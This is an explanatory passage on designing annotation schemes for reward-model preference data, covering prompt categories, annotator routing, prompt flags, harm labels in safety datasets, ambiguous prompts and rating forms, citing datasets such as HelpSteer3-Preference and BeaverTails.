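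An even split is also unusual in data from real users. A sample of 1,000 prompts with InstructGPT's proportions would contain 456 for Generation and 19 for Extract. Generation is so large that its average could hide very different results for poems and product descriptions, so dividing it would be more useful than dividing Extract. Developers can merge fine categories later without going back to the prompts, but splitting a broad one requires relabeling everything in it. However, fine categories give annotators more chances to disagree about where a prompt belongs.

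"Other" is for prompts that are clear but fit none of the named types. Without it, annotators would have to put such prompts in the nearest category, making that category less uniform. In InstructGPT's data, 3.5% of prompts were labeled "other", more than Closed QA or Extract. A short text box next to "other" would help show whether these prompts have something in common and should have their own category.

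Annotators should not use "other" for a prompt that fits several categories, such as the bulldog portrait, or for one they cannot understand. If they did, growth in "other" could mean that users have found a new use for the generator, that the rules for choosing a category are too vague, or that prompts have become less clear, and there would be no way to tell which.

### Who chooses the label, and when

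The person who wrote a prompt knows best what they wanted, but collections of real conversations seldom include the user's own label. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer it. The same person can sort the prompt and judge the outputs, as Xu and colleagues arranged, so that each prompt needs only one reader. Assigning the sorting to separate people requires an extra reading but lets them specialise in the schema and apply it more consistently. A language model can also assign the labels.

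If the label is meant to describe the request, it is safer to label the prompt before annotators see the images, as in ImageReward. An annotator who first sees eight versions of the bulldog portrait, five of them showing an actual dog in a suit, may choose Animals. The label would then partly record what the generator drew, and a later analysis might find that the generator puts too many dogs into Animals prompts simply because its dogs had led annotators to choose that category.

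A label used to find a qualified annotator has to reflect the answers as well as the prompt, because the annotator judges both. A question about sorting a list of names may look suitable for anyone, but one of the answers may be a program. The guidelines of Wang and colleagues require annotators without a programming background to skip a task if either answer contains more than trivial code, whatever the prompt asked for.

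### Categories that decide who does the work

HelpSteer3-Preference uses its categories mainly for such routing. Wang and colleagues divided the data into four subsets and set entry requirements for the annotators of three:

| Subset | Items | Share | Requirement for annotators | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No specialist requirement | WildChat-1M |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject | WildChat-1M |
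| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language | ShareGPT |

Both sources are collections of real users' conversations with chatbots. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Some instructions depended on the subset. Annotators for Code considered whether a program had enough comments and followed an established coding style, and those for Multilingual penalised answers in the wrong language.

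The four subsets are defined in different ways. STEM covers a group of subjects, Code a skill, Multilingual a matter of language, and General whatever is left. A German request for a corrected Python function therefore fits both Code and Multilingual, but the guidelines exclude it from both. Code annotators must flag tasks that are substantially in a language other than English, and Multilingual annotators must flag tasks that require coding. General and STEM annotators must flag both kinds of task. Annotators do not rate a task once it has either flag.

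Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains no items that belong to more than one of its areas, such as coding prompts in languages other than English. A larger sample with the same flags would not fill this gap. A project could instead record skill and language in separate fields and look for annotators who meet both requirements, such as programmers who read German. But the dataset's 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages make 182 combinations, so a project would have to choose the few that its users need most.

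The border between General and STEM is less strict. The guidelines include flags for code and foreign languages but none for advanced science, so an annotator without a physics degree has no matching box to tick for a difficult physics problem. They may search the web and find a relevant page but still be unable to follow the derivation. A box for "needs expertise I do not have" would catch some of these cases if annotators recognise the limits of their knowledge.

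The published agreement figures make it hard to tell whether the specialists judged better than general annotators would have. Weighted kappa for preferences was practically the same in General (0.896), STEM (0.894) and Code (0.897). These values come from different prompts and, like the overall 0.890, describe the cleaned data. A direct test would be to give both groups the same STEM prompts and have an independent expert check the answers they disagree on.

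Routing also makes the subsets harder to compare. Besides the difference in vendor, Multilingual has older prompts than General, since ShareGPT's prompts end in April 2023 and WildChat's end a year later.

### When two datasets use the same name

A category name can also suggest more similarity between datasets than there is. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on their Code subset and another only on STEM, then tested both on the coding parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench, another test set for models that judge answers:

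| Training data | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| STEM only | 68.5% | 66.7% |

The model trained on code did worse at judging code. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two test sets measure only whether a program is correct, while their annotators also considered comments and style. If so, "code" meant competitive programming in the tests and everyday software work in the training data. They did not test this explanation, for example by having annotators judge the same programs for correctness alone.

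Broad categories can also hide gaps in a dataset. A language model trained with one of Wang and colleagues' reward models scored 52.5 on the data analysis part of WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users, while GPT-4o scored 57.3. On creative tasks, the model scored 65.0 against GPT-4o's 59.1. Wang and colleagues think their dataset may contain too few data analysis tasks. Such tasks could fall under General, STEM or Code, so the sizes of the four subsets would not have revealed a shortage. A second label for the type of task, even on a sample of a few hundred prompts, would have given an early estimate of the share of data analysis tasks.

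### Describing intent in words

Annotators can write down what they think the user wants instead of choosing from a list. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI has contractors do this with real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user is asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of Cox's article, adds that the ratings run from one to seven.

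For the bulldog portrait, one annotator might write "a realistic painting of a man with heavy jowls" and another "a comic painting, half man and half dog". If both simply chose People from a menu, no one would notice that they had read the prompt differently. With the summaries, a developer can see why one preferred a sober portrait and the other a caricature. Writing the summary before seeing the responses also keeps the responses from influencing the reading that the annotator records.

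The summary is still only the annotator's guess. Ouyang and colleagues make the same point about InstructGPT, whose labellers had not written the prompts and might have understood them differently from the users. According to Cox, Project Lily's contractors sometimes also see an overview of what the user has previously tried to do with the chatbot. If the overview shows that the user has been writing jokes for a birthday card, the user more likely wants the caricature. But a reward model trained without the overview would learn to prefer caricatures without the information that justified the choice.

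Free text is also slow to write and hard to count. "A funny picture of a man" and "a humorous male portrait" mean much the same, but somebody has to decide that before counting them together. Summaries may also copy personal details from the conversation into a second place. For a large dataset, a practical compromise is to have annotators choose a category for every prompt and write summaries only for a random sample and for prompts where two annotators chose different categories.

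### How well annotators agree on categories

These projects report annotator agreement on preferences. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time about which output was better, and the figures for ImageReward and HelpSteer3-Preference also measure agreement on judgements of outputs. Comparable figures for the prompt categories in these datasets, or in PartiPrompts, are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a second annotator would have chosen the same categories.

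Measuring how often annotators agree on a prompt's category would take little work, because a second annotator only has to read the prompts. The agreement rate needs correcting for chance, particularly when one category dominates. If two annotators chose categories at random but in InstructGPT's proportions, they would agree on about 25% of prompts, mostly because both would often choose Generation. Raw agreement of 80% would then give a Cohen's kappa of (0.80 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.73. With ten equally common categories, chance agreement would be 10%, and the same 80% would give a kappa of about 0.78.

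Kappa for the whole schema can be good even when annotators never agree on a rare category, such as Extract. A table of which categories annotators confuse with each other would show this. If most of the confusion is between Extract and Closed QA, the developer can clarify the rule that separates them or merge the two categories.

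## Flagging problems in the prompt

Every prompt can have a category, but only a prompt with a problem needs a flag. The flag concerns the request itself, whatever the outputs look like. Annotation forms offer several other marks that annotators can confuse with it. The examples in this table are invented:

| Mark | What the annotator reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt flag | The request has a problem | The prompt contains a stranger's home address |
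| Skip | This annotator cannot do the task or would rather not | A prompt for a horror story upsets the annotator |
| Tie | The outputs are equally good | Two summaries of a letter are both accurate |
| "Neither response is valid" | Both outputs are too bad to compare | Both summaries describe a different letter |
| Error checkbox | One output has a particular fault | One summary gives the wrong date |

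If a form offers only a skip button, the developer cannot tell whether an annotator skipped a prompt because it was unreadable or because it was upsetting. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues reserve "neither response is valid" for pairs in which both responses rate 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and a clear prompt can produce such a pair. Their scale has no zero, so they ask annotators who find two responses equally good to slightly prefer the shorter one.

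### Eleven flags and the reasons for them

Wang and colleagues gave their annotators eleven flags, most of them with examples. They fall into six groups by reason:

| Reason | Flag | Flag this | Rate this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Real people's data | A real person's address or phone number | An email to an imaginary person |
| Wrong annotator pool | Substantially not in English | A task that requires fluency in another language | "Can you speak French, mon ami?" |
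| | Requires a further language | The story of Hansel and Gretel in German, for an annotator of French | |
| | Requires coding | A Python function for Fibonacci numbers | A JSON list of presidents' birthdates |
| Beyond the model's abilities | Requires missing tools or access | A summary of a web page behind a link | |
| | Too long | A 10,000-word essay | |
| | Concerns the assistant itself | The licence for the assistant's outputs | Who made ChatGPT? |
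| Out of date | Requires knowledge from after July 2024 | Most gold medals at the 2024 Olympics | Winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament |
| Legal risk | Advice on medicine, law, finance or insurance | Which stock to invest in | |
| | Copyrighted text | Song lyrics word for word | Who wrote Harry Potter? |
| Harmful content | Unsafe request | How to build a makeshift bomb | |

As the language and coding flags depend on the subset, General, STEM and Multilingual annotators have ten flags each, and Code annotators have nine.

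The out-of-date flag depends on a precise date. Annotators rate the question about Euro 2024, which Spain won in mid-July, but flag the one about the Olympics, which ended in August. Questions about the assistant probably have their own flag because the responses came from 17 models, and the correct licence for one model's outputs may be wrong for another's. A reward model trained on such answers could learn to favour the details of whichever model's response annotators preferred.

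None of the eleven flags covers unclear intent, which had a separate box on ImageReward's form. Wang and colleagues expect a good response to deal with ambiguity.

### Stopping at a flag or carrying on

In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators do not rate a task that has any of the eleven flags. The flags for unsafe requests, copyrighted text and high-risk advice apply regardless of the user's intent. For example, annotators must flag a prompt from a novelist whose hero has to build a bomb to escape from prison, and a request for a dialogue between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms. Ignoring intent makes the rule easy to apply, since an annotator cannot check whether someone is really writing a novel, but it also removes many legitimate requests.

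These flags are a second filter. Before annotation began, Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe tasks both automatically and manually, partly to protect the annotators.

Other forms record the problem and let the annotator carry on. In *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models in Urdu, annotators checked the answers and could flag a question whether or not they picked an option. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a preference dataset on harmful requests, used a similar rule. Its annotators ranked responses already labelled safe or unsafe. If a label looked wrong, they flagged the response and ranked it by the label they thought correct, and the research team reviewed every comparison that involved it. *PLLuM* (2025), a project on Polish language models, took a third approach and let annotators who were unsure how to proceed send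 a prompt to ethics coordinators.

Having annotators continue after they flag a prompt takes more of their time and, if the prompt is harmful, exposes them to more unpleasant material. But it lets the developer check whether annotators disagree more on flagged prompts, and keep the labels if they don't. It therefore makes sense for annotators to stop when a prompt contains personal data or a task they cannot judge, and to continue when the only concern is that the prompt may be unclear.

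### The case for dropping flagged prompts

The argument for exclusion has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Problem prompts lead to preference labels that are unreliable or unsafe to train on.
2. Such labels make the reward model worse.
3. Developers should therefore leave these prompts out.

The first premise is strongest when the annotator lacks the necessary skill. Someone who cannot read German has no basis for choosing between two German stories. The premise is much weaker for tasks beyond the model's abilities. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that neither model can open, one response may state that the page is inaccessible while the other contains a made-up summary. The honest response is clearly better, and the pair would be useful for training. When a prompt contains personal data, the label may be entirely reliable, and the reason for dropping the prompt is privacy.

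"Better" is ambiguous when a request is harmful. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to make methamphetamine. Detailed, accurate instructions would be both the most helpful response and the most harmful one. If the form asks only which response is better, some annotators will choose the instructions and others a refusal. A reward model trained on the first group's labels would give high scores to dangerous answers.

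Labeling errors do more damage when annotators share them than when they are random. Suppose 90% of well-informed people would prefer response A to response B. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If annotators reverse a random 20% of the labels, A wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the gap falls to about 1.0. The model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. But if most annotators lack medical training and choose the more confident of two answers about a drug, the model can learn to score the worse answer higher, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

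Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if dropping a prompt is the best remedy. A coding task that a General annotator flags could instead go to the Code annotators, and a medical question could go to a doctor. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in language models, similarly had parents compare 802 pairs of answers to risky prompts. The parents looked for problems such as subtle grooming, which other annotators might miss in a response without openly prohibited content. Finding suitable annotators costs more than dropping the prompt, but it replaces an unreliable label with a better one.

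### What the reward model does not learn

Users still send chatbots the kinds of requests that are excluded from annotation, including questions about symptoms, tenancy agreements and debts, and prompts with two possible meanings. When a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot on such requests, the model has to score answers using what it learned from other prompts. Wang and colleagues' examples for the high-risk flag include a person who feels depressed or suicidal and asks what to do. Their annotators do not rate answers to this prompt, even though the quality of the answer matters more here than for almost any other prompt.

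Excluding plainly harmful requests seems to reduce a reward model's safety performance only slightly. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different datasets and tested them on the safety part of RM-Bench. The models trained on their Multilingual and General subsets scored 94.1% and 93.5%, compared with 94.2% for a model trained on Skywork-Preference, which draws partly on the safety dataset WildGuard. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was already a finished chat model and had probably learned a good deal about refusing harmful requests, so a starting model without that background might do worse. The test also doesn't show whether a reward model can recognise the better of two ordinary answers about a drug dose.

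### How safety datasets label harm

Defenders of exclusion can reply that separate datasets cover the sensitive requests, with guidelines written for them. BeaverTails was an early one. Its prompts came mainly from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Ji and colleagues split the annotation into two stages:

1. Annotators check the question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. Several can apply. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
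2. Annotators rank all the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the second ranking, every safe response must come above every unsafe one.

When annotators judge the question and answer together, a harmful question with a good refusal counts as safe. Ji and colleagues defend this on the grounds that harmful questions are not always malicious, and that an assistant that rejects them outright loses the chance to steer the user somewhere better. This approach causes problems when developers combine datasets. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on safety policies for language models, notes that many moderation datasets treat the intent of the prompt as a safety matter in itself, so the same exchange can be labeled safe in one dataset and unsafe in another.

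BeaverTails annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time, but only 62.39% of the time on helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. Evidently, ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't make either comparison easy.

In the follow-up *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used 19 categories and added three levels of severity. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and requires national or international resources. A moderation model trained on these labels found 85% of the moderate cases and 64% of the severe ones, but only 47% of the minor ones, so the border between minor harm and no harm is the hardest to learn.

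Later datasets handle borderline cases differently. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), made at NVIDIA, lets annotators choose "Needs Caution" for content that is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Developers can then block or allow this content, depending on how cautious they want to be. Annotators who chose "Other" could describe the hazard in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into nine further categories, including malware and unauthorised advice. Annotators agreed about 74% of the time.

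Annotators for Aegis2.0 labelled whole conversations, so "unsafe" could mean a harmful question followed by a good refusal. To fix this, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the response was harmful. Models trained with these separate labels became substantially better at judging responses. A form that asks about the prompt and the response separately avoids the problem.

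*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the BeaverTails approach to prompts with images. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, grades safety from −3 to 3. Developers still train on these datasets. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses about 30,000 examples from BeaverTails-V. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) draws on BeaverTails, Aegis2.0 and PKU-SafeRLHF, and converts BeaverTails' categories by hand to fit its own.

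| Dataset | What the harm label applies to | Harm categories | Grades of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Question and answer together | 14 | Safe or unsafe |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Question and answer together | 19 | Minor, moderate, severe |
| Aegis2.0 | Whole conversation; response label added by language models | 12 core, 9 finer | Safe, needs caution, unsafe |
| BeaverTails-V | Question and answer, with an image | 20, in 9 groups | −3 to 3 |

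So the reply works fairly well for harmful requests, though the prompts may not be realistic. Language models wrote about 78% of PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts, and red-team prompts also differ from what ordinary users send.

The reply works less well for medical and legal questions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *ExpGuard* for harmful requests in finance, medicine and law that sound harmless to a layperson, such as a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts", the finance term for reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. Domain experts annotated the 2,275 test examples. Their labels can teach a model to recognise a dangerous request, but not to judge which of two harmless explanations of a diagnosis is more accurate. Somebody qualified has to compare the answers for that. The reply doesn't cover ambiguous requests at all, since they need not involve any harm.

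### Four ways to handle an ambiguous prompt

"Why is the sky blue?" is a clear question, but the best answer for a physics student differs from the best answer for a five-year-old. Dropping every prompt of this kind would remove a large part of normal use. The developer has at least three other options, and each puts the burden on somebody different:

| Option | Who resolves the ambiguity | Main risk |
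|---|---|---|
| Drop the prompt | Nobody | The reward model never sees such prompts |
| Let annotators guess | The annotator, silently | Labels mix several readings |
| Reward a clarifying question | The user, in the next turn | The chatbot asks too many questions |
| Add context | Whoever writes the context | The added context may not match what users want |

Dropping a prompt is reasonable if it has no sensible reading. To find such prompts, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving annotators an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often they use it, and not penalising them for doing so. A high rate can mean that the item is ambiguous or that the criteria are unclear.

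ImageReward's guidelines told annotators to infer the user's intent as best they could when a prompt was confusing. Guessing works when one reading is much more likely than the others. When no reading stands out, annotators choose between images based on different readings, and the preference pairs don't record which one they used, as with the bulldog portrait.

Wang and colleagues tell annotators that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question, and that they should generally prefer a response that addresses an ambiguity or a false premise. Annotators can tick a checkbox to mark a response that should have done so, but only if the omission makes the response confusing or misleading. They must leave it empty if the response follows a natural reading of the prompt. This limit helps avoid a reward model that always favours questions, which would train a chatbot to ask for clarification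 even when the meaning is clear from context, such as when a programmer mentions "Python". Annotators can reward a clarifying question only if the generator produces one in at least one of the responses.

### Inferring the context and judging within it

The fourth option has some theoretical support. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show that a reward model's error on an ambiguous prompt can come from a wrong estimate of what the user wants or from a wrong ranking of the responses for a user who wants that.

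Let $z$ stand for a context, such as "the reader is a child", and $p(z \mid x)$ for the share of users with prompt $x$ who are in that context. Within a context, $\Delta_z$ is the true gap between the scores of responses A and B. The ideal gap for the bare prompt is the average over contexts, $\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$. A hat marks the reward model's estimates. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$ splits the error into two sums:

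$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

$$\big|\Delta - \hat\Delta\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{judging within a context}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|}_{\text{inferring the context}}.$$

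Suppose response A explains the blue sky with the physics of light and response B with a flashlight. The numbers are invented:

| Context | True share | Estimated share | True gap (A − B) | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the physics | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The user wants an explanation for a child | 0.3 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −2.5 |

The reward model picks the right winner in each context but the wrong one overall. The true overall gap is 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.8 in favour of A, while the model's is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = −0.9, in favour of B. Of the 1.7 error, 0.5 comes from judging within the contexts and 1.2 from inferring the context. More comparisons without context might not correct this efficiently, but information about who asks the question would address the larger part directly.

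Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest that annotators spend some of their time specifying the context of ambiguous prompts instead of ranking responses to them. They expect this to require less data, because a prompt probably has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers. However, the context must not be too specific. A context such as "the user prefers response B" would make judging trivial, but inferring it would be as hard as writing the answer. The result is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't establish which part is larger in practice, and an ordinary reward model never estimates the contexts separately.

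The proposal only works if reward models use context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and the better response depends on the context. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is better when the context calls for nutritional facts, and the other when it calls for the economic impact. Without context, a reward model with 7 billion parameters was right 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. Adding a one-sentence criterion as context raised its accuracy to 86.7%, and training on such data raised it to 98.5%.

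These figures are flatteringly high because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data and the researchers deliberately made the choice easy once the context was known. Real preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, were harder to predict. The trained model scored 77.2% on them without context and 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. The score rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the user had preferred, partly because this leaked the answer into the context. The small gain from guessed contexts suggests that a guess, including one an annotator adds after the fact, is a poor substitute for knowing what the user wants.

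Information about the user may be a better source. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. Their model predicted 52.8% of these choices with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 of the user's earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. This is a reason to collect several judgements from the same person or to ask users about their purpose when they submit a prompt.

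### How often annotators flag prompts

Few projects publish a flag rate, and Wang and colleagues give none for their eleven flags. The closest figure comes from *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which had annotators describe the intent behind possibly harmful prompts. The researchers removed 222 of 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mainly because annotators had chosen "flag for removal". The rate for ordinary prompts is probably lower, because the researchers had picked prompts whose harmfulness was uncertain.

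Other papers lost data for different reasons. Choi and colleagues discarded 4.8% of their generated financial, medical and legal samples because no two of the three language models chose the same category. A sample could fail this test even if all three models considered it harmful. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which derives preferences from rules, lost 16 of 481 pairs. In 11 the responses tied, and in the other five at least one response fell outside the rules.

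The rate also depends on how many annotators must flag a prompt before it counts as flagged. In *UrduMMLU*, a flag from either of two annotators is enough. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 3% of sound prompts, independently of the others. If five annotators see every prompt and a single flag removes it, the project loses 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14% of its sound prompts. If three of the five must agree, it loses almost none, but it keeps prompts whose problem only one or two people noticed. One flag should be enough to remove a prompt containing a home address, because it may be that only one careful annotator spots it. A majority rule is better for unclear intent, since one puzzled annotator may have missed the point.

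## Rating, error checkboxes and comparison

If no flag stops the task, the annotator goes on to judge the outputs. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and one answer recommends boiling vinegar in it but forgets to mention rinsing. An annotation form can collect the annotator's opinion of this answer in four ways:

| Way of asking | Example | What the developer learns | Main cost | How it becomes training data |
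|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | 3 out of 5 | How good the answer is, but not why | One judgement per output | A model learns to predict the number |
| Error checkbox | "Key information is missing" | The type of fault, but not how serious it is | One check per output for every type of fault | A model learns to answer yes or no |
| Mark on the faulty part | A highlight where the rinsing should come | Where the fault is | Finding and marking each fault | A model learns to predict the marked places |
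| Comparison | Worse than the other answer | Which output wins, but not whether either is good | Reading two outputs for one judgement | A reward model learns to score the winner higher |

A model trained on scores usually minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the annotator's score. If the annotator gives 3 and the model predicts 3.4, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The model's scores then have a fixed meaning, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. But annotators use scales differently, and if one is always a point stricter than another, the model gets contradictory targets for equally good answers. A comparison avoids this problem because the annotator's strictness applies to both outputs.

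Checking for errors takes longer than giving an overall impression. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give overall scores to a pair of chatbot answers and £0.60 to check a pair for a list of errors. Comparing every pair also becomes expensive as the number of outputs grows, so many projects ask for a ranking instead.

A single yes/no question can be enough if the criterion is clear. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) had people mark images as "good" or "bad" matches for simple prompts such as "two green dogs in a city". The paper suggests that rankings would be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts, where people cannot judge a match just by checking details such as number and colour.

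### The response form in HelpSteer3-Preference

Most projects combine several kinds of question. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each of two answers from 1 to 5 on five axes, two of which come with checkboxes:

| Axis | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | Entirely wrong | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Incorrect information; key information missing; missed requirement; unwarranted refusal; outdated as of July 2024 |
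| Coherence and clarity | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | Irrelevant information; repetition; contradiction; awkward phrasing or formatting; change of style; unaddressed false premise, mistake or ambiguity; wrong language |
| Simple or complex language | A child under six could follow it | Requires deep expertise | None |
| Succinct or verbose | As short as possible | Particularly long or detailed | None |
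| Helpfulness | Not useful | Does exactly what the user wanted | None |

The two language axes, verbosity and complexity, describe an answer without judging it, so a 5 for verbosity is neither good nor bad. The guidelines let length or complexity decide a comparison only when the answers are tied on everything else.

A ticked box does not always count against an answer. If an answer gives Spain's football titles as they stood in 2021 and mentions that date, annotators must tick "outdated" but should not lower the rating. An answer with more errors can also be the better one. In one example, a user asks who won Euro 2024. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another gets the date and city right but names England. Both get the same tick for incorrect information, but the guidelines prefer the first because it gets right what the user asked.

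The box for an unaddressed false premise, mistake or ambiguity concerns a problem in the prompt, but annotators tick it for a particular answer. Suppose a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. Annotators tick the box for an answer that describes how relativity earned the prize, but not for one that corrects the user. A prompt flag would be the same for both answers, so it could not explain why an annotator prefers one of them. However, the box can't replace a prompt flag, because if both answers correct the user, neither gets a tick, and a developer who counts ticks will miss the faulty prompt.

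After rating an answer, annotators explain its helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other answer. They then compare the two on the scale from −3 to 3, which has no zero, and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines tie the comparison to the helpfulness scores:

| Comparison | Permitted difference in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Slightly better (−1 or 1) | 0 or 1 |
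| Better (−2 or 2) | 1 or 2 |
| Much better (−3 or 3) | 2 or more |
| Neither response is valid | Any, if both answers score 1 or 2 |

The short justifications show what annotators paid attention to. Wang and colleagues searched them for typical words and found that 49.4% mentioned correctness (62.4% for scientific prompts), 49.5% coherence and 31.2% verbosity. The verbosity figure is surprisingly high, since verbosity should rarely decide a comparison. Annotators may not have broken the rule, because the word list includes "detailed" and "comprehensive", which can also refer to completeness. Still, the figure gives the developer a reason to read some of the justifications, which they would not have had if the form didn't collect written reasons.

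### Two pairs with equal scores

Here are two invented pairs of answers to the question about the kettle. In the first pair, answer A explains in one paragraph how to boil vinegar and water, let the mixture stand and rinse the kettle. Answer B gives the same method in numbered steps and suggests lemon juice to anyone who dislikes the smell. An annotator finds no errors, gives both answers 4 for helpfulness, and prefers B.

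The scores are equal because a five-point scale is coarse. Suppose the annotator would have given A 3.6 and B 4.4 on a finer scale. Both round to 4, and the gap of 0.8 disappears. Two answers worth 4.4 and 4.6 would get 4 and 5, although they are much closer in quality. The comparison shows which answer is better but may not show by how much, since the guidelines allow only "slightly better" when helpfulness scores are equal. An annotator who finds B far easier to follow must either lower A's score or understate the preference.

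In the second pair, the checkboxes explain what the scores hide:

| | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correct method, but no mention of rinsing | Complete method, but claims that limescale is poisonous |
| Correctness | 3 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 |
| Box ticked | Key information is missing | Contains incorrect information |
| Comparison | Slightly better | |

The annotator gave C and D equal scores but preferred C in the comparison. The checked boxes suggest that the annotator minded D's false claim more than C's omission. One pair is weak evidence, but a developer with thousands of them can count how often annotators prefer a response with an omission to one with a false claim, and check whether the reward model ranks the responses the same way.

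### Training on scores and comparisons together

An ordinary reward model trained on these two pairs would learn only that B beats A and C beats D. Wang and colleagues also trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes an analysis of the answers before it gives its verdict. It predicts a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Write $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_r$ for these predictions and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_r$ for the human labels. As long as the model keeps to the required output format, its training penalty is

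$$|p_1 - g_1| + |p_2 - g_2| + |p_r - g_r|.$$

The human labels give answers A and B a score of 4 each and a ranking of 4, which means B is slightly better. If the model predicts both scores correctly but ranks B as "better" (5), the penalty is 1. If it ranks A as slightly better (3), the penalty is also 1, even though it has picked the wrong winner. The formula treats the ranking as an evenly spaced scale, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends on which answer wins.

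This generative model scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, slightly above the 82.4% and 73.7% of the best ordinary reward models. The comparison is confounded because the models started from different language models and the generative model also reasons before judging. It took about a hundred times as much computing to train as an ordinary reward model on the same data.

### Marking the faulty part of an image

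Checkboxes are less informative when almost every output has a fault. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected annotations on 18,000 generated images. In their test set, 926 of 995 images had at least one implausible region, such as a hand with too many fingers. A single box for "something looks wrong" would have been ticked for nearly all of them. Liang and colleagues therefore had annotators show where the faults were:

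1. The annotator clicks on implausible parts of the image, and separately on parts that do not match the prompt. Each click stands for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, so nobody has to trace outlines. In a square image, one disc covers about 0.8% of the area.
2. The annotator clicks on the words of the prompt that the image misrepresents or leaves out. If the prompt asks for a yellow cat and the cat is black, the word is "yellow".
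3. The annotator scores the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the text, aesthetics and overall quality.

Three people annotated each image. The researchers averaged the scores and turned the clicks into a heatmap, where a spot has the value 1 if all three annotators marked it and 1/3 if only one did. They set the word labels by majority vote, so a missing object that only one annotator notices is not recorded there, while a malformed finger that only one notices still appears in the heatmap.

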